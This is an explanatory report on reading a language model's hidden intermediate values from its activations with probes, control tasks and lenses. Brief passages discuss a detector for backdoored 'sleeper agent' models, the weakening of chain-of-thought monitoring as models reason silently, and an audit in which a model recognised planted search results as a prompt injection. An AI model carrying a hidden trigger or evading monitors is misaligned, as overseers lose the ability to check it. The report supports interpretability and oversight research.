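# Reading a Language Model's Intermediate Variables from Its Activations: Probes, Benchmarks and Validity

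## Intermediate variables and what it means to read one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Given "(3 + 4) × 2 =", it may print only 14. The usual way to get 14 is to add 3 and 4 first, which gives 7, but 7 appears in neither the question nor the answer. A value like this is an intermediate variable. If the model computed the 7, it held that value somewhere in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the question, and a suitable tool might recover it from them.

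Tools for reading intermediate variables are about a decade old. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place the first wave between 2016 and 2019, when researchers trained classifiers to extract properties such as sentence length or grammatical category from a network's activations. Those researchers catalogued many kinds of information present in networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues warn that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding that information there.

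In this report, the subject model is the language model whose activations someone reads. A reader is any method that takes activations and returns a claim about their contents. That claim is called a readout. Readers include probes (small classifiers trained on labelled activations), lenses (which turn an activation into a ranked list of words) and verbalizers (language models trained to describe an activation in sentences).

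### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies a position. At every position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which it passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector:

h(ℓ + 1, t) = h(ℓ, t) + u(h(ℓ, 1), …, h(ℓ, t))

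Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and u is the update that the layer computes. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. An activation here means the value of that vector at one layer and position. LLaMA-2 7B, a small model, has 32 layers, so a ten-token question yields 320 activations of 4,096 numbers each.

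The vector at the bottom of the stack encodes little beyond the identity of the current token. At the top, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, called the unembedding, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and it uses those scores to choose the next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass.

In the formula, the update at position t uses only positions up to t. The 4 comes after the "3", so the activations at the "3" cannot hold the sum, and a reader that reports 7 from them is guessing. The earliest position that could hold the sum is that of the 4, and the closing bracket and the equals sign are also candidates.

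The residual stream is also the only channel from one layer to the next. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues from this that when a model solves a problem in several serial steps within a forward pass, the intermediate results must be in the residual stream. In the paper's example, (3 + 4) × 2, one layer must write the 7 to the residual stream so that a later layer can read it. The argument shows where the 7 would be if the model computed the answer in these steps, but not whether it did.

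### What counts as an intermediate variable

For factual questions, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) defines the intermediate variables as bridge entities. A question gives a starting entity e₀ and a chain of relations, each of which turns one entity into the next, so that e₁ = r₀(e₀), e₂ = r₁(e₁), and so on up to the answer eₖ. The entities between e₀ and eₖ are the bridge entities. In "the capital of the state that contains Dallas", e₀ is Dallas, the first relation leads to Texas, which is the bridge entity, and the second leads to Austin, which is the answer. A question with two relations, like this one, is called a two-hop question.

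Arithmetic needs a slightly more general definition, because the 2 in (3 + 4) × 2 is used only after the first step. Let x be the input and y the answer. An intermediate variable is a quantity v = f(x) such that y = g(v, x), changing v alone would change y, and the value of v appears in neither x nor y. In this example, v is 7 and g doubles it.

Input features, such as the digit 3, the multiplication sign or the fact that a question is in English, fail this test because they are already in the text. The final answer fails because the model is about to output it, so a method that finds 14 in the late layers has found the upcoming output. A step in visible reasoning also fails. If the model first writes "3 + 4 = 7", the 7 becomes part of the input for every later token, and anyone can read it without looking at the activations.

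It is easy to accidentally break the requirement that the intermediate value appear in neither the question nor the answer. In (3 + 4) × 1, the intermediate value and the answer are both 7, so a readout of 7 could reflect either one. In "the capital of the state that contains Tulsa", the intermediate value is Oklahoma, which also appears in the answer, Oklahoma City.

An intermediate variable belongs to one method of solving a problem, and the model may use another. Someone who computes (3 + 4) × 2 as 3 × 2 + 4 × 2 gets 6 and 8 along the way, but never 7. Similarly, a model that has seen Dallas and Austin together in thousands of documents may link them directly. *Layer-Order Inversion* formally describes both possibilities. A model might take the single steps one by one, or it might have stored the composed relation "capital of the state containing" as a unit. Looking for Texas in the activations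 therefore tests a hypothesis about the model, which can be false even when the model's answer is right.

### Evidence that hidden steps occur

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) ran an early broad test on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

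For the first hop, the researchers took the activation at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'", projected it onto the model's vocabulary and recorded the score of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They then changed the phrase to refer to someone else, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'", and counted how often the original phrase gave the higher score. Chance would give 50%. At the best layer, the smallest model reached 71% and the largest 78%. When the researchers changed the relation instead of the song ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"), the figures were 63% and 76%.

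The test for the second hop is whether the model uses the bridge once it has it. The researchers calculated whether shifting the activation in the direction that raises the score for Stevie Wonder would move the model's predictions closer to the ones it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, compared with 50% for a network with random weights. Both hops succeeded together in up to 46% of cases for the smallest model when the song was changed, and in 38% when the relation was changed, compared with 25% expected by chance.

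Two unrelated events with rates of 71% and 64% would coincide about 45% of the time, so the joint figure adds almost nothing to the separate rates for the two hops. Results also varied widely between types of question. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types (23%) showed strong evidence of both hops. The paper's introduction describes these as types where the full pathway occurs in more than 80% of cases, but the paper's threshold for the two hops together is 0.8 squared, or 64%. Yang and colleagues also noted that the second hop did not improve with model size, and suggested that this might indicate a fundamental limit of current architectures or training.

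A model can also answer a two-hop question correctly without any hidden step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could get this right because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often occur in the same text, so they removed questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter control: training models on invented facts that no other document could contain. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one of the facts was real.

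Newer models do considerably better on natural facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions they had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning (called "chain of thought", or CoT). One question asks which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, but few documents mention these two facts together. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The flat second-hop curve in LLaMA-2 therefore did not show a general limit on how well language models can answer multi-hop questions without written reasoning.

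Small models, however, can do poorly on two-hop questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, on questions that required identifying an unnamed person to find a birth year. When asked for a birth year directly, with no preceding text, every model scored above 99%. On the two-hop version, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and most models stayed near random guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the advantage of even the best models. This matters when choosing a subject model, because a reader that finds no Texas in a small model may be working correctly if the model never computed it.

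Every study above except the first infers hidden steps from correct answers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper, gives more direct evidence from arithmetic. It reports what a lens returned as Claude Opus 4.5 processed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", numbering layers from 0 to 100 by depth. The values reached the top of the lens's list in the order the calculation needs them: 21 around layer 71, 42 roughly eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

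Factual questions leave more room for an explanation that involves no intermediate step. The *Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives one for the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might combine a general "Frenchness" with a general "is a capital city" to reach Paris, without a separate step that identifies France. The reviewer thinks this unlikely, chiefly because replacing the intermediate value in the activations at the middle layers is more effective than replacing the answer there. It remains possible for any question on which nobody has made that comparison.

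### Why hidden steps matter more in 2026

Developers oversee their models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out. This works less well as models solve more problems without written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards present-day safety work. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and concludes that methods that inspect activations directly have become more urgent.

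The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports the same trend from outside the companies. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-deployment tests that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. In one of the tests, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, with no written working. The best of the models tested earlier reached problems estimated at about 6 minutes for such a student. A 40-minute problem presumably has many intermediate results, and the model wrote none of them down in this test.

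The cause seems fundamental to how developers build these systems. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reasoning without a written chain of thought improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and also with some changes of architecture. Developers pursue better text prediction anyway, and the researchers expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models scale.

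### From a correct readout to a claim about the model

Suppose a reader takes the activation at the equals sign of "(3 + 4) × 2 =" and returns "7". We can conclude that the model computed 7 and used it only if four separate things are true, each of which supports a stronger claim than the one before.

| Step | What must hold | What one may then say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The readout is correct more often than chance | The reader can name the sum |
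| 2 | It is correct because of the activation, and not because of what the reader knows or can infer | The activation carries information that fixes the sum, or at least narrows it down |
| 3 | The activation holds the value itself, and the reader did not compute it from other material | The model computed 7 |
| 4 | The model's later computation uses the value | The model computed 7 and used it to reach 14 |

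The first step takes care because chance accuracy depends on the questions. If both digits in the bracket run from 1 to 9, there are 17 possible sums, and guessing evenly among them is right about 6% of the time. But 9 of the 81 combinations add up to 10, so a reader that ignores the activations and always returns "10" is right 11% of the time.

Step 2 is hard to establish when the reader is itself a language model, because it has learned from its own training that Dallas is in Texas. If it is given the question, or if its instructions hint at American geography, it can produce "Texas" without any activation. The readout would then be correct every time, but it would be evidence only about the reader.

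Step 3 fails when the reader, rather than the subject model, carries out the hidden step. The activation at the equals sign may hold a 3, a 4 and a plus sign, copied from earlier positions, and the reader may add the numbers. Similarly, a reader may recover the word "Dallas" from the activation and supply the state from its own knowledge. Such a reader still passes step 2, because swapping in an activation from another question would change the readout. Any activation that preserves the whole question mathematically determines the sum, whether or not the subject model ever added anything. "The activation holds 7" therefore has a definite meaning only relative to a stated kind of reader with limited abilities. A value is decodable when a reader of that kind can recover it.

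A model can also compute a value that is present in its activations but does not affect its answer. The review of the Anthropic paper describes how a model processes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model has no information about the words that follow, so it retrieves a range of facts about him, including Chicago. A reader that returns "Chicago" there would correctly report what the activation contains, even though the model does not use that fact to produce its answer, "basketball".

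Only an intervention, meaning a change to the activation during the model's run, can settle step 4. For example, we can replace the 7 with an 8 and see whether the answer changes from 14 to 16. Anthropic's researchers ran an equivalent test on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When they replaced the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant", its top answer changed from 8 to 6. The second-hop measurement by Yang and colleagues was an earlier, gentler attempt at the same kind of test.

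We can conclude much less if a reader fails to find the 7. The model may have taken the route through 6 and 8, or the 7 may be at a layer or position that nobody checked, or in a form that this reader cannot recover.

How many of the four steps are needed depends on the use. A monitor that raises an alarm when a model's activations suggest deception can be useful at step 2, because by then it provides information that the text alone does not. An explanation of why a model misbehaved needs all four steps. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and an investigator who stops at step 3 could name a consideration that was in the activations but did not affect what the model did.

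## Probes: small classifiers trained on activations

A probe is the oldest and simplest kind of reader. A researcher picks one variable, such as the sum in "(3 + 4) × 2 =", and trains a small classifier to predict it from the subject model's activations. The probe receives only the activations, not the question, so if it predicts the sums in new questions more often than chance, the information must have come from the activations. A carefully tested probe therefore passes step 2 of the argument more easily than a reader with its own knowledge of the world. Step 3 is harder because the probe learns from many labelled examples and may learn to do the addition itself.

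### Training a probe

Researchers usually choose which variable to probe for by guessing how the model solves the task. One way to compute ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B is to raise B to the power D, divide N by the result, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) trained probes to predict the result of each of these steps from the activations of small arithmetic transformers.

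In our example, the researcher writes a program that generates questions of the form "(a + b) × c =" and labels each one with a + b. With digits from 1 to 9, there are 729 questions and 17 possible sums. The researcher runs the subject model on every question, saves its activations at each layer and position of interest, and trains a separate probe for each combination of layer and position.

The number of probes grows quickly because each combination of position, depth and variable needs its own. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied a small model that reasons in hidden vectors instead of written words. For a problem with three inputs, the study used 288 probes, covering 12 positions, four depths and six variables (three inputs, two intermediate states and the answer).

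A linear probe has the form

p = softmax(W h + b)

where h is the activation, W is a matrix with one row for each possible value of the variable, and b holds one number per value. Multiplying a row by the activation and adding the matching entry of b gives a score for that value. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the readout is the most probable value. For LLaMA-2 7B, with 4,096 numbers per activation, a probe for 17 sums has 69,632 weights in W. Training adjusts W and b to raise the probability of the correct labels, and leaves the subject model unchanged.

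A multilayer probe, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), inserts at least one hidden layer:

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁ h))

Here g replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe respond to combinations, such as "the first digit is 3 and the second is 4", that a single weighted sum cannot isolate.

When the variable is a quantity, researchers often use linear regression instead and report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) did this for two numbers that the model had to combine. Regression recovered the first, a difference, at the 27th token and the second at the 57th, both with R² close to 1. When the researchers swapped the positions, both probes did badly. The failure to recover the second number at the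 27th token was expected, because the model had not yet read the text up to the 57th. The failure to recover the difference at the 57th token is more informative, because the model could have copied it forward but apparently did not do so in a form that regression could recover.

### Why the test items must be new

A random split of the 729 questions into training and test sets would be nearly worthless. The questions contain only 81 different pairs of digits in the bracket, so a test question such as (3 + 4) × 2 would almost certainly share its pair with a training question such as (3 + 4) × 5. The activations at the 4 are identical for these two questions because the text up to that point is the same, so a lookup table of training activations would get the test question right.

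The researcher should therefore hold out whole pairs of numbers. If every question containing 3 + 4 is in the test set, the probe can still learn to predict 7 from the activations for 2 + 5 and 1 + 6, but it will predict 7 for 3 + 4 only if the activations for 3 + 4 have something in common with those. The test set should also include phrasings that were absent from training, because a probe trained on "the mother of the singer of" may learn features of that phrase. With regression, the researcher can even hold out a value, for example by removing every sum of 7 from the training set.

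### The probe may do the arithmetic

Testing a probe on pairs of numbers held out of its training data rules out memorized answers, but the probe could still be doing the addition itself. If the activation encodes 3 and 4 but not their sum, an MLP probe could learn addition from its training examples and return 7 for a pair it has never seen.

A linear probe can also do the addition itself. If one direction in the activation gives the value of the first digit and another gives the value of the second, a linear regression can add the two. A linear classifier can add by giving each candidate sum s the score 2s(a + b) − s², which is a weighted sum of the digits a and b plus a constant. For 3 and 4, the scores of 6, 7 and 8 are 48, 49 and 48, so the classifier picks 7. Using a linear probe is therefore a weaker safeguard for sums than for products, because no weighted sum of two digits' values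 gives their product in general.

Barez and colleagues describe the general problem as the difference between a property that can be computed from an activation and one that the activation encodes. For some uses, the difference hardly matters. They discuss a detector for "sleeper agents", models that researchers have trained to behave dangerously when a trigger appears. The detector uses a single direction, the average activation after "yes" to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" minus the average after "no". In the original experiments, this direction separated triggered from untriggered behaviour almost perfectly. Detecting such behaviour needs only step 2, so the detector is useful even if it computes part of the answer itself.

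### Why "the information is there" means little

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put the objection in its most general form. They treated probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation A reduces uncertainty about the variable V:

I(V; A) = H(V) − H(V | A)

H(V) is the uncertainty about V, in bits, before observing A, and H(V | A) is the uncertainty that remains after observing A. For the sum of two random digits from 1 to 9, H(V) is about 3.88 bits. The question's text X determines the sum, so the mutual information I(V; X) is also about 3.88 bits.

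The model computes the activation from the text, and processing can lose information but cannot add any. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(V; A) ≤ I(V; X)

Pimentel and colleagues then assumed that no two inputs give exactly the same activation, which is very plausible for vectors of thousands of real numbers, at least if we ignore rounding. Under that assumption, one could in principle recover the text from the activation, so the two sides are equal. The activation at the equals sign would hold all 3.88 bits as soon as the model had mixed in any trace of the earlier digits, even if the model added them much later or never.

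They concluded that anyone who wants to know how much information the activations contain about a property should use the most powerful probe available, contrary to the usual advice to keep probes simple. A probe's average prediction error gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They saw no difference between a probe that extracts a property and one that learns the task. But they acknowledged that, on this view, we would learn about language from a perfect probe and nothing about the model.

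Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, an early transformer, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. They estimated how much information each held about parts of speech, and the estimates for BERT were higher in only five of eleven languages. In theory, BERT's activations cannot hold less information than the words themselves, so the shortfalls in the other languages reflect how hard it was for the probes to extract the information from limited data. The theory does not account for this difficulty. Pimentel and colleagues suggested that future work should concentrate on ease of extraction, but they did not define it.

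When a model computes 7 in step 3, it seems to turn information that was spread over two digits into a form that later layers can use directly, without adding information about the sum. Evidence for this has to come from a change in how easily a probe of limited capacity can recover the value. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports such a change for additions of three and four numbers. Linear probes for the sum and the carry were below 10% accuracy through layer 23 and exceeded 80% from about layer 24. A probe that could do the addition from copied digits would have succeeded as soon as the digits were available in a suitable form. The sharp rise therefore means that either the sum or a usable copy of the digits appeared around layer 24, and probes for the digits would help to tell which.

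### Control tasks and selectivity

A year earlier, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a practical test of how much a probe learns by itself. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from before transformers were widely used, for each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it for every occurrence, so if "dog" drew the tag for a past-tense verb, it had that tag everywhere. No model could have learned these assignments from ordinary text, so the probe has to memorise them.

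Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

The linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly with the real tags and 71.2% with the random ones, so its selectivity was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The MLP was slightly more accurate on the real tags, but its result is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's because it could learn an arbitrary assignment of tags to words almost as well.

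| Probe for parts of speech | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was the usual way to restrain probes at the time, did not reliably help. On the harder task of predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically, an MLP reached 92.3% accuracy and a simpler bilinear probe 89.0%, but the MLP scored even higher on the control task, at 93.0%. Hewitt and Liang accepted that one might still choose an MLP in such cases, since the simpler probe could not extract some of the grammatical information.

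Pimentel and colleagues disagreed with the design because it penalises probes for memorising, and knowing a language involves memorising many words. The ideal solution to the control task is a table that looks up each word and guesses the most common tag for unknown ones, with no learned weights. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising.

A more serious problem for intermediate variables is that control tasks detect memorisation, and a probe can add two digits without memorising anything. Suppose we give each pair of digits a random "sum" between 2 and 18 and hold out whole pairs for testing. No probe can do better than chance on this control, because the label of a new pair is random. A probe that adds digits copied into the activations would therefore get excellent selectivity. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*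 (2026) shows a version of this effect for variables defined on short word sequences. Its training and test sets had no sequences in common, so the control probe's R² was always negative and selectivity was higher than the real probe's score.

By contrast, the same study found negative selectivity throughout training in both models tested for two measures of sentence structure, the length and depth of grammatical dependencies. Selectivity was negative because word identities were easier to read than the real labels. But it rose steadily, so the negative values did not mean that the models were learning nothing about structure.

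### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, questioned the assumption that success on a control task depends only on the probe, not on the model being probed. They ran the random-tag task on GPT-2, a small transformer, and on a copy with all its weights reset to random values. On the copy, an MLP probe's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7%, and a linear probe's fell from 48.8% to 35.8%.

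In the control task, the probe has to identify the word from the activation as well as learn the random table, so the task is easier when the activation makes words easy to identify. This can distort comparisons between methods. Li and colleagues developed an alternative to probes that turns the task into a prompt and learns a short prefix of vectors that steers the model to answer it. It had the lowest selectivity of the three methods they compared (19.8 points, against 40.8 for the linear probe). But on the randomised GPT-2 it hardly beat guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learned the least by itself.

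Hewitt and Liang used this dependence in their own analysis. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). They suggested that the first layer's higher accuracy came from word identity being easier to read there. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same activations. When the activations differ, it reflects both how well the probe reads the property and how easily it can identify the input.

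### Measuring effort by description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with a measure of how much effort it takes to achieve it. The measure is the smallest number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a simple rule predicts the labels from the activations, the sender can use that rule to shorten the message.

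In their online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. For the first block she has no rule, so each label costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible values. With 17 possible sums, that is about 4.1 bits. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on this block, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next one. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, that label costs only 0.15 bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

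L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that needs few examples produces a short code. A second method, the variational code, charges for the complexity of the probe's weights directly, and removes units that are not worth their cost.

With this measure, the gap between real and random tags became much larger. On ELMo's first layer, an MLP probe got 97.5% accuracy on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, but the online codes were 96 and 515 kilobits long. On the layer of plain word vectors below it, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%), but the code was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302. The variational code led to the same conclusion. Starting with 1,000 units in each of two hidden layers, the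 first-layer probe for real tags kept 55 and 35, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

Voita and Titov also found description length more stable than accuracy. Over ten probe designs on the word-vector layer, accuracy was higher on the random task than on the real one in eight, while description length was shorter for the real task in all ten. Description length does not fully solve our problem, however, because addition is a simple rule, and a probe that does the addition itself could also give a short code for the sum at one layer. A large drop in code length between two layers that both hold the digits would be better evidence that the model had computed something in between.

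### Probes on untrained models

A network with random weights has not learned to add, so if a probe can recover sums from its activations, the probe must be doing the addition. An untrained model is therefore a more direct test of step 3 than random labels are.

In an early comparison of ELMo with a version whose upper layers were random, Voita and Titov found that the probe's accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. The drop was small because random layers mix the information about a word without destroying it, and a word's identity is nearly enough to determine its part of speech. Description length differed more clearly, at 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 for the random one.

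A probe's accuracy on a randomised model depends on which weights are random. That version of ELMo kept its trained word vectors, so it retained much of what the model had learned. When Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2's weights, an MLP probe's accuracy on parts of speech fell from 94.0% to 47.9%. That is still far above the 12.6% a probe would get by always predicting the most common tag.

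A probe must do better on the trained model than on an untrained one, but this is not enough to show that the trained model computes the sum. Training may have taught the subject model to copy the digits to the equals sign in a cleaner form, which would help a probe that adds them itself even if the model does not. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a closer comparison, in which the model is trained on data where the property has the same value in every example, making it useless for the model's task. Probes were still able to predict the property from the resulting activations, so a property can be decodable from a trained model that had no reason to learn it.

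### Predicting the activation from the features

Probes also have trouble with correlated variables. A probe for "noun or verb" may rely on word identity, and a probe for Texas may rely on the word "Dallas". Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this by reversing the direction. Their Encoding Probe takes a list of features and predicts the activation by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. They measure the share of variation in the activations that the features fail to explain:

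unexplained variance = 1 − R²

They then remove one group of features, refit the regression and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. If word identity already accounts for everything that part of speech could explain, removing part of speech doesn't raise the unexplained variance, even if an ordinary probe could easily decode part of speech.

Decoding features from activations and reconstructing activations from features can give very different results. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but removing the speech-sound features hurt the reconstruction more than removing the speaker did. In a version trained to identify speakers, the top layers were devoted almost entirely to the speaker, although probes could still decode speech sounds from them. For BERT, the result supported the claims of earlier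 probing work. Word features explained more than grammatical features, but removing the grammatical ones also made the reconstruction worse, so the grammar was not merely a by-product of word identity.

The same approach could test for the 7 in our example. We would fit the activations with one feature for each first digit, one for each second digit and one for each sum. If the activation contains only copies of the two digits, the sum features should not improve the fit on new pairs, even though an ordinary probe could decode the sum. A clear improvement would suggest that the activation holds something specific to 7. The test would miss a sum that the model stores only as a size along one direction, because the digit features can reproduce it exactly.

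Shen and colleagues warn that the ranking of features depends on how many numbers describe each group and how rich they are, and that linear regression may miss nonlinear relationships. The method also shows only associations. Finding out whether the model uses a feature requires an intervention, such as removing the direction a probe has found.

### How studies in 2026 use these controls

Recent studies often design the control to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a written chain of reasoning would lead to the correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. For the control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at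 the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) than their controls. The average margin was about 0.28 for the LLaMA model and 0.26 for the Qwen model.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used selectivity to filter MLP probes on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the task of naming an object's colour, six probes had the right colour among their ten best guesses in more than 82% of cases. They would have counted as successful readouts without the filter, but they failed the selectivity test. There are few common colours, so a list of ten covers most of them whatever the activation contains.

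Some random-label controls don't test what their name suggests. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question for a vision-language model a random answer letter and reported selectivity above 25 points at one position and below 10 at another. The study tested its probes on held-out questions. Because each question's letter was random and independent of the others, no probe of any size could predict the held-out letters, so the control essentially measures chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs. Its control probes stayed within about 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy available from position alone, while most of the real probes were close to 100%. This is good evidence that the real probes used the activations and not a leak between training and test data, but it is little evidence about whether they did some of the computation.

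*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses no control tasks for its probes of character counting. It argues that the problem they address, a probe memorising a label for each word, does not arise in its setting, and it relies on a linear probe without a bias term. This is a reasonable defence against memorisation, but as we saw, a linear probe can still add values together itself.

A control also has its own margin of error. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to look for signs that a model had seen benchmark questions during training. The probes compared suspect questions with others that the model had presumably not seen, but any difference in topic or style could also help separate the two sets. Braun estimated this effect and subtracted it. Accounting for the uncertainty in that correction raised one result's p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, so it was no longer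 significant. The same caution applies to selectivity, because it is also a difference between two estimates.

### What a failed probe shows

A linear probe can miss the 7 for the same reasons as any other reader, such as looking at the wrong layer, or because the researcher had too few examples to train it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which probes for values such as the depth of nested brackets, says that low accuracy means the information is either not captured or not linearly accessible. Barez and colleagues list "not encoded" among the conclusions that low probe accuracy cannot support.

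When a simple reader fails to find an answer in the activations, a stronger probe can help show whether the answer is there. Nadaf describes ten cases in which a simpler reader found no trace of the answer, even though adding a suitable vector to the activations made the model produce it. An MLP probe recovered the answer in five of them. No reader recovered it in the other five, so the answer may have been absent before the vector was added, or present in a form that none of them could read.

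A probe's failure is more informative when the same procedure works elsewhere. In *The Shape of Addition*, linear probes failed up to layer 23 and then succeeded at later layers of the same model, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the earlier failures. The finding applies only to linear probes at the positions tested. If the sizes of the digits had been linearly readable at those positions, a linear probe could have added them, so the model had probably not yet brought them together there in a linearly readable form.

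## Lenses: reading an activation as a list of words

A lens scores every token in the subject model's vocabulary against an activation and returns the highest-scoring ones. For the prompt "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is", these might be "Texas", "state" and "capital". One lens per layer can therefore return tens of thousands of different values, including values that nobody thought to look for. To train a probe for the state in this prompt, a researcher must first decide to look for states and then label examples, neither of which is necessary with a lens.

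*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, gives an example from a safety audit. Claude Opus 4.5 ran a web search that returned fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and it ignored them in its answer. A lens applied inside those results produced "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently identified them as a prompt injection, meaning text planted to manipulate it. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writes in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* that he would not have thought of this explanation on first reading.

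### The logit lens

Every lens borrows the model's own last step. After the final layer L, the model normalises its vector (rescales it to a standard size), then applies the unembedding matrix U and a softmax:

p = softmax(U norm(h(L, t)))

The logit lens applies the same step to the activation at an earlier layer ℓ:

p = softmax(U norm(h(ℓ, t)))

A logit is a score before the softmax. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. Yang and colleagues applied the same idea to a single token in their first-hop test, which recorded the score of Stevie Wonder's name.

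The logit lens leaves out the updates that the remaining layers would add. This omission is small in the last few layers. In the middle layers, the readout makes sense only if the model already stores Texas in the direction that U uses for the token "Texas". If the model stores it in another direction and later layers convert it to the direction U uses, the logit lens returns unrelated tokens.

### The tuned lens

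Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, called the logit lens brittle and proposed learning the translation. Their tuned lens adds an affine map, which is a matrix A and a constant vector b, for each layer:

p = softmax(U norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ, t) + b(ℓ)))

Training keeps the subject model fixed and adjusts A and b to make p match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It needs no labeled data because the target comes from the model itself. The tuned lens was more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

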